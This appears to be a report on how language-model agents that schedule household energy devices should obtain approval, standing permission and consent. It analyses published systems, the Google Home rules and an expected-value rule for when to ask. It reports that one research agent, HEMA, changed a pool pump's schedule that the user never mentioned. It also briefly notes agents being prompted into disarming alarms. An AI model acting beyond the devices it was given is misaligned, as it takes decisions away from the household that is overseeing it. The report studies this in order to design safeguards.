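# Consent and approval for language-model agents that control household energy devices

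## Household energy agents and the kinds of permission they can have

A household energy agent is software that schedules and runs the larger electrical devices in a home. Older products, called home energy management systems, require their owners to enter charging powers, finishing times and temperature limits in the exact format the software accepts. In the last few years, researchers have added a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so that people can say what they want in ordinary words. The result is a language-model agent, a system in which the model chooses and calls software tools, in this case ones that read or control household devices.

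A household energy agent can start a dishwasher at two in the morning or warm a house before anyone is awake. When it may do this without asking first depends partly on the household and partly on the software, because the software determines when a person can refuse.

### Why the hour matters

Under a dynamic tariff, the price of electricity changes through the day. *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, Moses and colleagues, 2026) uses Octopus Agile in its simulations, a British tariff with a separate price for each half-hour, which households learn only a day ahead. *A User Study on Contrastive Explanations for Multi-Effector Temporal Planning* (2024) defines a dynamic tariff more generally as a series of time steps, each with one price for the electricity a home buys from the grid and another for the electricity it sells. The selling price matters to a home with a battery,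 which can charge when electricity is cheap, power the appliances when it is expensive, and sell what is left over.

Running the washing machine, dishwasher and car charger when electricity is cheaper saves money. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (El Makroum, Zwickl-Bernhard and Kranzl, 2025) uses figures of 2.0 kW for two hours for the washing machine, 1.8 kW for 90 minutes for the dishwasher and 7.4 kW for six hours for the car charger. The car takes 44.4 kWh, more than six times as much as the other two together. At illustrative prices of 30p and 10p per kWh, charging it would cost £13.32 and £4.44 respectively.

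A heat pump uses electricity to move warmth from outside into the house, and it can run early because the building itself holds the heat. The sums are easy to do by hand. Michelon, Zhou and Morstyn (2025), in *Large Language Model Interface for Home Energy Management Systems*, model a well-insulated house that needs 2 kWh of heat to warm by one degree and loses 1 kW for every ten degrees between indoors and outdoors. With 20 °C inside, 5 °C outside and the heating off, the house cools at about 0.75 °C an hour, so it takes nearly three hours to drift down to 18 °C. Heating before a price rise buys those three hours. (Their house has a plain electric heater, but the logic carries over to a heat pump.)

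In one worked example, a household on a tariff with a cheap night rate paid about £16 for consumption that would have cost about £31 if scheduled without regard to price. Jonah and colleagues simulated a week that cost £72 if every appliance started at once, £51 with a midnight timer and about £25 with a language-model agent. Both results come from simulations of one household over a short period, and the timer alone achieved £21 of the roughly £47 saving in the second.

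### One request, from sentence to charger

Suppose someone says in the evening, "Have the car ready by seven and keep it cheap." The model first has to turn this into settings. "Seven" presumably means 07:00 tomorrow, "ready" means a full battery or at least six hours of charging, and "cheap" means the lowest total price that still meets the deadline. An approval gate, a point in the software where an action waits until a person confirms it, could be placed here. The agent would show its interpretation of the request, and the person could correct a mistake, such as the wrong seven o'clock, that later scheduling calculations would not detect.

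Next the agent fetches tomorrow's prices, and it may also check the household's calendar to see when the car has to leave. El Makroum and colleagues' system reads Google Calendar through OAuth, the standard way for an account holder to give one service access to another. Requiring permission before the agent gathers this data protects privacy more than it protects the car, and people usually grant that permission once, at set-up, and then forget about it.

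The calculation itself is short. The same system divides the day into 96 quarter-hours, of which the car needs 24 in a row. If $c_t$ is the price in quarter-hour $t$, the agent wants the start $s$ that makes

$$\sum_{k=0}^{23} c_{s+k}$$

as small as possible while still finishing by 07:00. With a planning day that begins at midnight, only five starts qualify, from 00:00 to 01:00. On the Austrian prices for 15 October 2025 the cheapest was 00:15, which has the car full at 06:15.

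An approval gate at this stage shows the user a finished plan, for example one that starts at 00:15, finishes at 06:15 and has an estimated cost. This is probably what most people imagine when they hear that an agent will "ask first". How useful the approval is depends on how accurate the plan's figures are. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents* (He and Jazizadeh, 2025) tested a prototype with 120 questions and commands and scored it at 86% on controlling devices but 49% on estimating costs. A person who approved that prototype's plans because they looked cheap would often have relied on a wrong cost estimate.

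The next step is the tool call, a structured command from the model to outside software. Here it would specify the appliance (`ev_charger`), the first quarter-hour (`start_slot=1`), the length (`duration_slots=24`) and a reason. An approval gate is most reliable at this step because nothing physical has happened yet, and ordinary code can hold the command until a person approves it, whatever the model has written in the conversation. A validator, non-AI code that checks the command against fixed limits, also belongs here. Jonah and colleagues recommend one after seeing models explain a deadline correctly and then miss it.

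A validator's pass is easy to confuse with a person's approval, especially when both are called "authorization". In *Physically Constrained Agentic AI for Energy Scheduling*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026) built an agent that plans the use of a heat pump, a car and two appliances together, and they use "authorization" to mean that their checking code has accepted a schedule. The code checks that the schedule stays within power limits, completes appliance cycles and keeps the indoor temperature at 22–24 °C during occupied hours. In the final test, one of the two models they compared produced a schedule that passed every check but set the car to charge at 18:00 and cost 88% more than the best possible plan. No residents were involved, so the test does not show whether a household would have wanted that schedule.

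The software can ask for approval as late as the moment before the charger switches on. At 00:15 the person is asleep, so the software needs a rule for what to do if nobody answers. Once charging starts, it can only send a message and offer a stop button. When the software asks later, people know more exactly what they are agreeing to but have to reply at a worse hour.

### Who picks the schedule

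Published systems differ in how much of this path the model controls. Michelon and colleagues use the model only at the beginning, to collect eight settings from the user: the home city, the number of electric cars, the hours at which the user comes home and leaves, the lowest and highest comfortable temperatures, and the first and last dates of the period. The model has two tools, one for asking the user a question and one for storing an answer. A conventional optimiser then chooses the heating and charging power for every time step. It minimises the bill while ensuring that the car is full at departure and the house stays between the two temperatures.

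The optimiser follows the stored settings, so the risk is that a setting is stored wrongly. Michelon and colleagues tested three small open models with users simulated by another language model, at three levels of vagueness. Their best configuration stored 88% of the settings exactly right on average, falling from 97% with clear answers to 79% with rambling ones. Dates and temperatures were the hardest to store correctly. Asked for a maximum temperature, a simulated user might reply that it was "between 18 and 19 degrees", and the model could store 18.5 where the right value was 19. The storing tool would accept 18.5 because it checks only the format. The error is small, but the optimiser would apply it at every step of every day, and a household that had approved "my comfort settings" would have no single action to object to.

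El Makroum and colleagues go further and let the model schedule the appliances itself. One copy of the model acts as orchestrator, working in a loop of reasoning, acting and reading the result (a pattern known as ReAct). It has six tools: fetch prices, read the calendar, add up prices over every possible window, call a specialist, schedule an appliance, and finish. The specialists are three more copies of the same model, with instructions for the washing machine, the dishwasher and the car charger. Each runs the window calculation once and returns a recommended start time. The orchestrator is instructed to fetch prices first, then read the calendar if the request involves the car, then call the specialists, scheduling each appliance after its recommendation, and finally summarize the plan for the user. These instructions include no confirmation step, so the user learns of the plan only after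 the appliances have been scheduled.

The window tool finds the cheapest start time, while the model interprets the request, determines the deadline and commits the schedule. The system infers when the car must be ready from a recurring calendar entry, office hours from eight to six on weekdays, and assumes 07:00 if it finds no deadline. The benchmark formula requires charging to end at least half an hour before the next event, which is too late for someone who lives more than half an hour from the office. El Makroum and colleagues acknowledge that their test did not strain this inference, because the cheapest window ended well before the deadline and so cost and punctuality never conflicted.

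They ran the system 75 times on a single day, 14 October 2025, with live prices and three open models. It wrote its schedules to files and switched on no real appliance. With only a washing machine to place, every model found the cheapest slot in five runs out of five. With all three appliances the results split:

| Model | Runs that scheduled all three appliances | What happened otherwise |
|---|---|---|
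| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5, all at the lowest possible cost | – |
| Qwen-3-32B | 1 of 5, with the car at a costlier time than necessary | Incomplete schedules |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 of 5 | In four runs, the washing machine alone |

These models are well behind the current ones, and their output format was part of the problem. Jonah and colleagues got the same Qwen model to commit all three appliances in every run once it sent structured tool calls instead of text that a program had to parse. The type of failure still matters for permission, because an approval gate can only hold actions that the agent proposes. If the agent leaves out the car, there is no action to hold, and the household finds out at seven. A person would have some chance of noticing the gap if the gate showed the whole plan next to the original request, but not if it prompted for each appliance separately.

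Some designs fall in between. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) describes an agent for a site with several car chargers. The model reads the request, calls a solver for the schedule and explains the result, and every number it reports comes from the solver. When the models had to write the schedule without a solver, they broke hard limits.

A third design divides the work by type of request. *Multi-Agent Home Energy Management Assistant* (Jung, 2026) presents HEMA, which runs four parallel classifications of what the user wants and takes a vote. If the vote is tied, it offers the user buttons to clarify. It then passes the request to one of three agents, which handle analysis of the home's energy data, general knowledge and device control. HEMA met the user's goal in 91.9% of 295 simulated conversations. The control agent, working on a simulated home, met the user's goal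 in 97.1% of its conversations.

The finer measures are more informative about permission. When simulated users asked HEMA to prepare the heating and the water heater for a holiday, it sometimes changed the pool pump too, and only 70% of its device changes in that scenario were to devices the user had named. Jung regards this as reasonable energy-saving initiative rather than failure. A homeowner might agree, or might have had a reason for the pump's timetable, but either way nobody had given the agent permission to change it. Jung also reports an "action confirmation rate", which measures how often the agent tells the user afterwards that it has done something, not how often the user approves an action beforehand. On car charging, 77.8% of the scheduled actions counted as correct, although two of the misses were commands to stop charging at an expensive hour, which a household might well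 have welcomed.

### Heating the house at four in the morning

Jung's "confirmation" is one of several terms that this field doesn't clearly distinguish. A single example can show how they differ. Suppose the agent plans to run the heat pump from 04:00, while electricity is cheap, to warm the house from 18 to 21 °C before the morning price rise.

*Approval* is a person's agreement to a single proposal. For example, at ten in the evening a phone shows the plan for the night, the temperature and the expected saving, and someone taps "yes". That approval covers only that night, so the agent has to ask again the next day.

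*Standing permission* is given in advance and covers a class of actions within stated limits: "You may heat the house to 21 °C between three and six in the morning whenever the price is below 12p." The agent can then act on any night that meets these conditions without asking. If the forecast is cold enough that the agent would need to heat the house to 22 °C, the action falls outside the limits and the agent has to pass the decision to a person, which is called escalation.

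*Notice* is a message that the agent sends without waiting for an answer. The agent may send it before acting ("The house will start warming at 04:00") or afterward ("The heating ran from 04:00 to 06:00"). Notice alone gives the agent no authority to act, even if the household receives it every night.

*Override* means that a person stops or reverses the agent's action. For example, someone wakes at half past four, too hot, and turns the thermostat down. This counts as an override only if the agent leaves the thermostat down and the control is within reach of someone half asleep.

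*Consent* is broader than any of these. It is informed, voluntary and revocable agreement to be subject to the action. The person knows that the heating may run while they sleep and roughly how that will affect their comfort and their bill, could have refused, and can change their mind later. Somebody who taps "yes" at ten in the evening to clear the screen has approved the heating but has not meaningfully consented to it. A person can also consent to an arrangement without approving any individual action, as people do when they put a boiler on a timer.

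### From operator to observer

Household energy agents can be placed on the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The paper defines an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to work without the user's involvement, and it names each level after the user's role. The scale is for AI agents in general (the paper's running example is a research assistant), so the household column and the last column below are this report's application of it.

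| User's role | Control the user keeps | The car request | Permission in play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Does the planning; the agent acts only on command or after approval | The person reads the prices the agent fetched and orders a start at 00:15 | Approval of each action |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan and can take over any part | The person drags the start to 01:00 and runs the dishwasher by hand | Approval, with override by taking over |
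| Consultant | Gives preferences and asks for changes, but does not take the controls | The agent asks whether 80% charge would do, then plans | Answers that shape the plan and can harden into standing permission |
| Approver | Sets conditions beforehand; answers when the agent is stuck or the action is consequential | The car charges every night within limits; the agent asks only if it cannot be full by seven | Standing permission, with approval for the exceptions |
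| Observer | Reads a log; has an emergency off-switch | The car charges; the log says so | Notice, and override at its crudest |

The table has no row for consent because every level needs it. Consent becomes harder to secure towards the bottom of the table, where one early agreement has to cover years of actions that nobody reviews individually.

On this scale, the user in El Makroum and colleagues' system is close to an observer after making a request. The user in Michelon and colleagues' system is a consultant for one conversation and is then not involved while the optimiser runs. A household can therefore hold different roles at different times, and also for different devices, such as approver for the car and operator for the battery.

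Two of Feng and colleagues' arguments apply well to the home. They treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from capability. Developers can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a limited one run unattended on a simple job. If that is right, better models will not settle when an agent should need permission, though they will change the consequences of mistakes. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly what the agent's tools allow it to do. A household that never connects the agent to the battery's export function does not need an approval prompt for exporting, because the agent cannot do it.

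People who see many approval requests may stop reading them and approve them automatically. It is also hard for an agent to tell reliably which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

### Control against savings

The case for automation is that people often fail to adjust their energy use themselves. In *Take the Load Off*, Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment on demand response, the practice of cutting or shifting electricity use in response to grid conditions or prices. Households belonged to one of three programmes: fully automated, app-enabled or manual. The researchers randomised the timing of the peak events at which each household was supposed to cut back. Households with automated responses cut their consumption five times as much as those that had to take any action. The app-enabled households had smart technology to make the action easier, but they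 responded no better than the manual ones. Bailey and colleagues conclude that the time, effort and attention required may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of technology.

Households can also find automation tolerable. *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices* reports a trial that encouraged randomly chosen households to switch on a thermostat feature that responds to time-of-use prices. The feature reduced air-conditioning during the most expensive part of the afternoon and let homes get warmer than occupants preferred, but people seldom overrode it. The paper's interpretation is that they accepted a little discomfort to save money. That is plausible because they had switched the feature on themselves, but overrides would also be rare if some of them had not worked out why the room was warm.

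The case for asking is stronger with a language-model agent, which neither study involved. A thermostat feature does one known thing, whereas a language-model agent interprets sentences, infers deadlines from calendars and, in HEMA's case, occasionally adjusts a pump nobody mentioned. People also know things that no tariff or calendar contains, such as an early flight, a visiting parent who feels the cold, or a baby who wakes when the washing machine spins, and a prompt lets them supply that knowledge. One can also argue for asking even when the agent makes no errors, because choosing a cold evening to save money is different from having a program choose it for you, even if the temperature and the bill are the same.

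How much the two sides conflict depends on what the agent asks about. Approving every setting is impractical for some devices. A dishwasher needs one start time, but Zhao and colleagues plan a heat pump as 96 power levels a day. Approving one plan each evening is feasible, but it would put the household in a position close to that of the app-enabled group in the experiment, which had good technology and a small daily chore. Tapping to approve a finished plan is less work than remembering to turn things off, so the loss may be smaller than fivefold, though the experiment does not show by how much. Its result is a much stronger argument against recurring prompts than against a single conversation at set-up about the car's deadline, the temperature limits and the devices the agent may touch, because the automation can run after that conversation.

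## Which actions need confirmation

If people tire of prompts, an agent should ask for confirmation only when the user's answer could change something. Six properties of an action bear on that: whether someone can undo it, how large the loss could be, whether it endangers health or property, whether it affects people other than the user, whether it binds the household to a contract, and how unclear it is what the user wants.

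### The six tests

An action can usually be reversed only for a limited time. If a car starts charging at an expensive hour, someone can stop it and lose only the money already spent on electricity. But if a car needs six hours of charging by seven in the morning and hasn't started by five, it can't be charged in time. Someone also has to notice the action soon enough to reverse it. A household will soon feel that the thermostat has been lowered, unless everyone is away for the weekend.

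How much a possible loss matters depends on the gain, which is often small for one device on one night. Moving the dishwasher from an hour when electricity costs 30p per kWh to one when it costs 10p saves 54p, so a mistake that costs £20 wipes out 37 nights of savings. The loss also depends on the device and the day. An uncharged car may cost its owner nothing on a Sunday but a taxi fare on a Monday.

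Risks to health and property need a separate test because a scheduler minimises the electricity bill, which doesn't include harms such as damage from a burst pipe.

An action's effect on other people is easy to miss. Running a washing machine at three in the morning saves money for the person who pays the bill, but the spin cycle wakes someone sleeping on the other side of the wall. Deciding who may consent for a whole household is a separate problem, but an agent can at least recognize that the person approving the action is not the person it disturbs.

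Unlike a device command, a contract still binds the household after everything is switched off. The household may have to pay a fee to leave, or pay different prices for a year.

Asking the user helps when the agent is unsure what the user wants, but not when it is unsure about conditions such as the weather. If the agent has assumed a 07:00 deadline because the calendar was blank, the user can quickly correct it, but if the agent is unsure how cold tomorrow will be, the user probably doesn't know either. Uncertainty about what the user wants is greatest where the agent has filled a gap in the request, as Jung's agent did with the pool pump.

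Loss and doubt trade off against each other, since a mistake that would cost little can be fairly likely before it is worth a prompt. A serious risk to health or signing a contract in someone's name doesn't trade off against 54p in the same way, so it would be a mistake to score an action on each test and add up the marks.

### Seven actions

The last column of this table is a judgement based on the six tests.

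| Action | Can someone undo it? | What could go wrong | Where the doubt lies | Ask or act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging a home battery overnight | Mostly; some energy is lost in the battery | A few pounds, or more if the car needed the same supply | Plans for the morning | Act, within limits |
| Draining it below the backup reserve before a storm | Only until the power fails | No fridge, heating controls or medical equipment in a power cut | Very little: the household chose the reserve | Ask, and take silence as no |
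| Shifting a heat pump by one degree | Yes, within a few hours | Mild discomfort, or worse for a baby or a frail person | Who is at home | Act between agreed temperatures |
| Switching the heating off in frost | Not once a pipe has burst | Water damage, illness | How long the house will be empty | Block below a fixed indoor temperature |
| Skipping a hot-water disinfection cycle | Only by running it soon afterwards | Legionnaires' disease | Whether the user knows what the cycle is for | Block skipping; allow a change of hour |
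| Starting a dryer in an empty house | Someone can stop the drum remotely, but not a fire | Fire, which can spread to neighbours | Whether the household accepts the risk at all | Leave it off unless the household has agreed beforehand |
| Changing tariff | Sometimes, within a cancellation period | Exit fees, a year of worse prices | How the household will use electricity in future | Always ask the account holder |

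Draining the battery's reserve is the clearest case for asking the household to confirm. Selling a 4 kWh reserve at 30p per kWh would earn £1.20. In a power cut, the same energy would run a fridge, a router and a few lights, drawing 200 watts in total, for 20 hours. The household also chose to keep that energy when it set the reserve, so the agent would be overriding a recorded preference on the kind of night the reserve was meant for. Tesla's Storm Watch feature does the opposite, charging home batteries ahead of severe weather.

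The danger of turning off the heating depends on how long it stays off. Michelon and colleagues modelled a well-insulated house at 18 °C inside and −5 °C outside. Their heat-loss figures imply that without heating, the rooms would cool by about two degrees in two hours, reach 5 °C in about 17 hours and reach freezing in about 30, though pipes in a loft or an outside wall would reach freezing much sooner. Pausing the heating through an expensive evening peak therefore does no harm to the plumbing, but an agent that switches everything off because it is told "we're away until Monday" could let the pipes freeze and flood the house. The American Red Cross advises people who leave home in cold weather to keep the heating at 55 °F (13 °C) or above.

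The limit on what an agent can change without confirmation should apply to the resulting temperature as well as the size of the change. The World Health Organization's 2018 housing guidelines give 18 °C as a safe indoor temperature for the general population in cold seasons, and suggest that vulnerable people may need more. Lowering the temperature by one degree is therefore trivial from 21 to 20 °C but questionable from 18 to 17 °C.

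The hot-water disinfection cycle is the safeguard that a cost-minimising scheduler is most likely to remove by accident. Legionella, the bacterium that causes a severe pneumonia called Legionnaires' disease, multiplies in water between about 20 and 45 °C. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, advises storing hot water at 60 °C or higher. Heat pumps work more efficiently at lower temperatures, so many systems keep the tank at around 50 °C and heat it further every week or so to disinfect it. A scheduler may treat this extra heating as an expensive load that nobody requested. But heating a 200-litre tank from 50 to 60 °C takes only about 2.3 kWh. With an immersion heater, that costs about 70p at 30p per kWh and 23p at 10p, so moving the cycle to a cheap hour saves two-thirds as much as skipping it.

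A confirmation prompt would be a poor safeguard for the 60 °C cycle that controls Legionella in a hot-water tank. Asked "Skip tonight's 60 °C cycle and save 70p?", people who don't know why the cycle exists are likely to say yes, and the water looks the same either way. A validator should prevent the interval between cycles from growing too long, whatever the model proposes or the user approves.

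The US National Fire Protection Association advises people to turn off their dryers when they leave home or go to bed, but those are often the hours when a dryer is cheapest to run. Many dryers can be started remotely only after someone has pressed a button on the machine. This shows that someone was at the dryer and probably loaded it, but not that anyone is still home.

Changing tariff can be hard to reverse. In Britain, someone who signs up for a tariff online generally has 14 days to cancel, but their old tariff may no longer be on sale by then. The change also affects what the household's existing permissions allow. "Run the heating whenever the price is below 12p" might cover five hours a night on one tariff and most of a windy weekend on another.

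### A rule for asking or acting

Blocking an action or always asking first works for the extreme cases, but most of an energy agent's work falls between them. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote the classic paper on these middle cases, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software can take the next step. His test case was LookOut, a program that read an email in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the reader wanted to arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, offered to help, or drafted the appointment without asking.

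Horvitz assigned values to acting and not acting, both when the user wants the action and when the user doesn't. The expected value of each option, including asking the user, changes linearly with the probability that the user wants the action, and the best option changes at two probability thresholds. The software should do nothing below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one.

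A household agent's question may go unanswered, or get a careless answer, so it helps to write both possibilities into the sums. Let $p$ be the chance that the household wants the action, $B$ the benefit if it does and $L$ the loss if it does not. Doing nothing is worth zero. Acting silently is worth

$$V_{\text{act}} = pB - (1-p)L.$$

If the agent asks, let $r$ be the chance that someone replies, $d$ the chance that a person who replies catches a bad proposal, and $c$ the cost of the interruption, which people bear whether or not they answer. If nobody answers, the agent does nothing. Asking is then worth

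$$V_{\text{ask}} = r\,[\,pB - (1-p)(1-d)L\,] - c.$$

The formula assumes that a person who replies always says yes to something they want. Subtracting one expression from the other shows when asking is better than acting:

$$(1-p)L\,[1 - r(1-d)] > (1-r)\,pB + c.$$

The left side is the loss that asking prevents. The right side is the benefit the household misses when nobody replies, plus the burden of being interrupted.

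In an invented example, a home battery takes 10 kWh overnight at 10p per kWh, which costs £1.00. The next day it returns 9 kWh, after conversion losses, and each kWh replaces electricity at 30p. That is worth £2.70, so $B$ = £1.70. The agent is right about what the household wants on 95% of nights. On the other 5%, the battery takes supply capacity that the car needed, and someone spends £20 on a taxi. The household replies to half of the agent's prompts, and each interruption costs it the equivalent of 10p.

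Acting silently is worth 0.95 × £1.70 − 0.05 × £20, or about £0.62 a night. If everyone who replies catches every mistake ($d$ = 1), asking is worth slightly more, at £0.71. If they catch only half of the mistakes ($d$ = 0.5), asking is worth £0.46 and the agent should act without asking. If the mistake costs £5 instead of £20, perhaps because there is a public charger on the way to work, acting silently is worth £1.37, while asking is still worth £0.71 even if $d$ = 1.

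The quality of the checking matters more than these single figures suggest. Keeping the other numbers fixed and varying $p$ gives the range in which each option is best:

| Loss if unwanted | Mistakes caught by those who reply | Do nothing | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | All | Below 12% | 12–95% | Above 95% |
| £20 | Half | Below 87% | 87–94% | Above 94% |
| £5 | All | Below 12% | 12–84% | Above 84% |
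| £5 | Half | Below 64% | 64–79% | Above 79% |

Asking is the best choice across most of the range when users are careful, but only in a narrow band when they miss half of the mistakes. In that second case, an agent that is 80% sure should drop the £20 idea instead of offering it. If users approve without reading and catch nothing ($d$ = 0), asking is never best, because $V_{\text{ask}}$ then equals $rV_{\text{act}} - c$, which is below $V_{\text{act}}$ when acting is worthwhile and below zero when it isn't.

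When the agent asks also matters. If it asks at nine in the evening and 90% of prompts get a reply, asking is worth £0.90 even when people catch only half of the mistakes, which is again better than acting without asking. The break-even reply rate in that case is about 64%. Asking is worth least when the charger is about to start and everyone is asleep, because few prompts get a reply. The result also depends on treating silence as a refusal, since the household then loses the benefit of the action whenever nobody answers.

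Horvitz also recommended that software do less when it is unsure, provided it does the smaller task correctly. The battery agent could charge 5 kWh and leave the rest of the supply for the car. That would halve the benefit but might remove nearly all of the loss, and the agent would not need to wake anyone for approval.

The rule's weak point is the estimate of $p$. With a £20 loss and perfect checking, the boundary between asking and acting is 95.4%, and the example used 95%. A hundred nights of records at that rate would contain about five unwanted charges, give or take two, so even after months of use a household might not know whether $p$ was above or below the boundary. Choosing wrongly in this case would matter little, since the two options differ by only about 9p a night. The rule is more useful for actions well away from the boundary. It is least reliable for rare actions with large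 losses, where the agent has few records from which to estimate $p$ and an overconfident estimate costs the most.

### Being asked, and other people's losses

The formula leaves out the value of choosing for oneself. This value is not part of $L$, because people can lose it even when the agent does what they would have chosen. To include it, one could subtract a fixed amount $k$ from the value of acting silently. In the battery example with perfect checking, asking was already slightly better than acting silently. With $d$ = 0.5, a household that valued being asked at more than about 16p a night would prefer the prompt.

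With $k$ in the formula, though, a large enough saving always justifies acting without asking, and it shouldn't if being asked is a right. The case for treating it as a right seems strong for a bedroom temperature and weak for the start time of a dishwasher, which few people would regard as a personal decision. Households could reasonably draw that line in different places, so it would be better to ask them at set-up than to infer the answer from complaints.

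The formula also leaves unclear whose loss $L$ is. Suppose a bill-payer's agent proposes turning down the heating in the back bedroom, where a grandmother sleeps. The bill-payer would save money while she got cold. Even if $L$ counts her discomfort in full, the prompt still goes to the bill-payer, who is sitting in a warm kitchen and may have no way of knowing that the proposal is a bad one. This makes $d$ low for losses that fall on someone else.

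Rare disasters raise a different difficulty. The US Fire Administration estimated that dryers caused about 2,900 fires a year in American homes in 2008–2010, with five deaths, 100 injuries and $35 million of property loss. If some 90 million dryers each run 250 loads a year, the property loss is less than a fifth of a cent per load. By that arithmetic, saving even a few pence justifies running the dryer at any hour, contrary to fire-safety advice. The average includes dryers that someone is watching, so it understates the loss when nobody is there to smell smoke, but it is hard to believe that the loss is then a hundred times higher.

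Either the advice against running a dryer in an empty house is too cautious or expected loss is the wrong measure, and there is a case for each. An empty house has nobody in it to be hurt, so running a dryer while a family sleeps may be worse in that respect. But a household can sensibly refuse to take a tiny risk of losing its home to save 40p, just as it pays more for insurance than the expected payout. People can make this decision once, in a calm moment. Asking again before every load would interrupt them without giving the agent new information.

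### Locks and thermostats on Google Home

The main alternative to weighing probabilities is a fixed list of actions that always need confirmation. Google Home, Google's platform for connecting and controlling household devices, has had one for years. *Policy changes and certification requirement updates for Smart Home Actions* (Klopfenstein, 2021) announced that developers had to add a second verification step to any action that could leave a device unprotected, such as unlocking a door. Developers could let users opt out of this step after it was set up. For appliances with a heightened safety risk, such as cookers, Google asked for a safety certificate instead. A certificate is evidence of how the manufacturer built the appliance, so it can't show whether anyone is at home when the appliance starts.

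Google's developer policy requires verification for any operation that may put a device into a "non-secure or disabled state". Its examples are unlocking a door, turning off a camera, disabling a security system and opening a device that may be unsafe to open. Switching off a boiler in January also disables it in the ordinary sense of the word, but the policy doesn't list this as an example.

The detailed list in Google's *Secondary User Verification* requires developers to ask for a PIN before switching a camera on or off, opening a door, garage, gate or window, unlocking, disarming an alarm, or restarting, updating or reconfiguring a router. The list omits thermostats, boilers, water heaters, dryers and chargers. Its only energy-related entry is for air conditioners in Japan, where changing the temperature requires a spoken or tapped yes. Outside Japan, a Google Home user can turn off the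 heating in freezing weather without confirmation.

Google's list of supported devices also suggests that thermostats, heaters, boilers, water heaters, dryers and chargers don't require verification. All of them have local control (control over the home network rather than through the cloud), and a note in the list says that device types without it lack it either because they require verification or for a technical reason. This evidence is not conclusive, because windows also have local control and opening one requires a PIN. The list has no separate entry for home batteries or heat pumps, so their treatment would depend on which device type the manufacturer registers them under.

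Google restricts energy control mostly by deciding who may build it. The developer policy bars apps that use the Home APIs, Google's software interface for outside apps, from running demand response or other programmes whose main purpose is saving energy, unless Google approves them in writing. It also forbids putting users' physical safety at risk, and gives algorithmic changes to thermostat settings as an example. Developers may change device settings only with the user's knowledge and consent, and the user must be able to reverse any change easily. These protections are substantial on paper, but they bind the developer and don't require any particular command to wait for the user's confirmation.

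Until recently the "developer" was usually a company. On 16 September 2026 Google launched Home MCP, which lets people connect their own AI agents to their homes through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking language models to outside tools. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that any agent supporting the standard can connect and then reach every device, including thermostats. Agents still cannot unlock doors. Early access is open to US subscribers to a $20-a-month plan, who have to create a Google Cloud project and set up the credentials themselves. Google's release note says the agents interact with the home "safely", while the setup guide, which Constantin quotes, warns of "unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

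Google's published rules do not require a household energy agent to get approval before it changes a thermostat setting. Any approval step comes from the agent's own software or the device manufacturer. It is less clear whether Google's ban on unapproved energy-saving programmes applies to someone who tells a personal agent to cut the heating bill. The policy covers interfaces that Google adds later and programmes that serve consumers as well as utilities, but it does not mention Home MCP.

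People also give broad permission when they connect an ordinary outside app. According to Google's *Manage third-party app control of smart home devices*, the manager of a home grants access by device type, and the app then links automatically to any future device of that type, so permission for water heaters also covers one bought three years later. The manager can choose devices individually only if they are sensitive, which Google's *Data security and privacy on linked third-party app* describes as devices that can give physical access to the home or share sensitive data, such as locks. Google doesn't specify whether a thermostat counts as sensitive, although its readings can reveal when people are out.

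According to Google's *Permissions API*, an app that its maker has not registered with Google, such as a hobbyist's, can serve only designated test users, but it receives every device in the home. Withdrawing permission also carries a risk. Google warns that automations created by an app stop running as expected once someone removes the app's access. If one of them was keeping the house above 13 °C, the household could lose its frost protection.

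### Fixed categories or case-by-case judgement

Fixed categories have advantages over the expected-value rule. A validator can enforce them, and a household can learn them in a minute. They also don't depend on the agent's estimate of $p$, which is hard to rely on when the same agent is proposing the action. *Mesa-core*, a software library for agents that control the popular home-automation program Home Assistant, takes a similar approach. Given a device and an action, it returns "allowed", "ask the user first" or "no". It addresses the problem that an agent can't tell which devices are safe to control and may disarm an alarm if a prompt leads it to.

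A category catches only the dangers that whoever wrote it had in mind. Google's list works well for actions that could let a stranger into the house, but poorly for those that could harm the people inside. Adding "thermostats" to it would not help much, because the agent would then have to ask about every one-degree change. For energy devices, the useful categories combine a device with a value and a circumstance, such as a thermostat target below 13 °C while it is freezing outside, or a battery discharge past the reserve during a storm warning. A system could block or require confirmation for a short list of such actions and use the expected-value rule for the rest.

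Google's system already supports such conditions. When someone gives a voice command, the device maker's server can return an error code that means "challenge needed". Google Assistant then asks the user the question and resends the command with the answer. The maker can decide case by case whether to require a challenge. Google gives the example of a door that opens without one when the owner's key fob is nearby. A heat-pump maker could use this to accept a setting of 20 °C immediately but ask for confirmation of 10 °C during a frost.

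The maker would have to choose the type of confirmation carefully, because a language-model agent relaying the command may be able to answer a yes-or-no question itself, without any person approving the action. The agent cannot supply a PIN that the household has never given it. Google offers both types of confirmation and recommends the PIN for security devices.

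## Standing permission: turning preferences into limits

An agent that asks for approval only for unusual actions needs some other permission for routine ones. Often it has only a stated preference, such as "keep my bill down", and it would be convenient if that permitted anything that lowers the bill.

### Does agreeing to a goal mean agreeing to the means?

Step by step, the argument for reading the sentence that way is:

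1. The household has told the agent to keep the bill down.
2. Switching off the freezer would keep the bill down.
3. Anyone who agrees to a goal agrees to the means of reaching it.
4. So the household has agreed to let the agent switch off the freezer.

The first two premises are true, so the argument depends on the third. Some version of it must be true, or nobody could delegate anything. A person who sends a driver across the country with a parcel doesn't have to authorise each tank of fuel. Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) uses this example to explain a rule of American law, which gives someone acting for another person (the "principal") authority for acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". The rule doesn't authorise the driver to sell a house, because no reasonable person would think the delivery called for it. Although the rule concerns people rather than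 household software, it is a carefully worded and much narrower version of premise 3.

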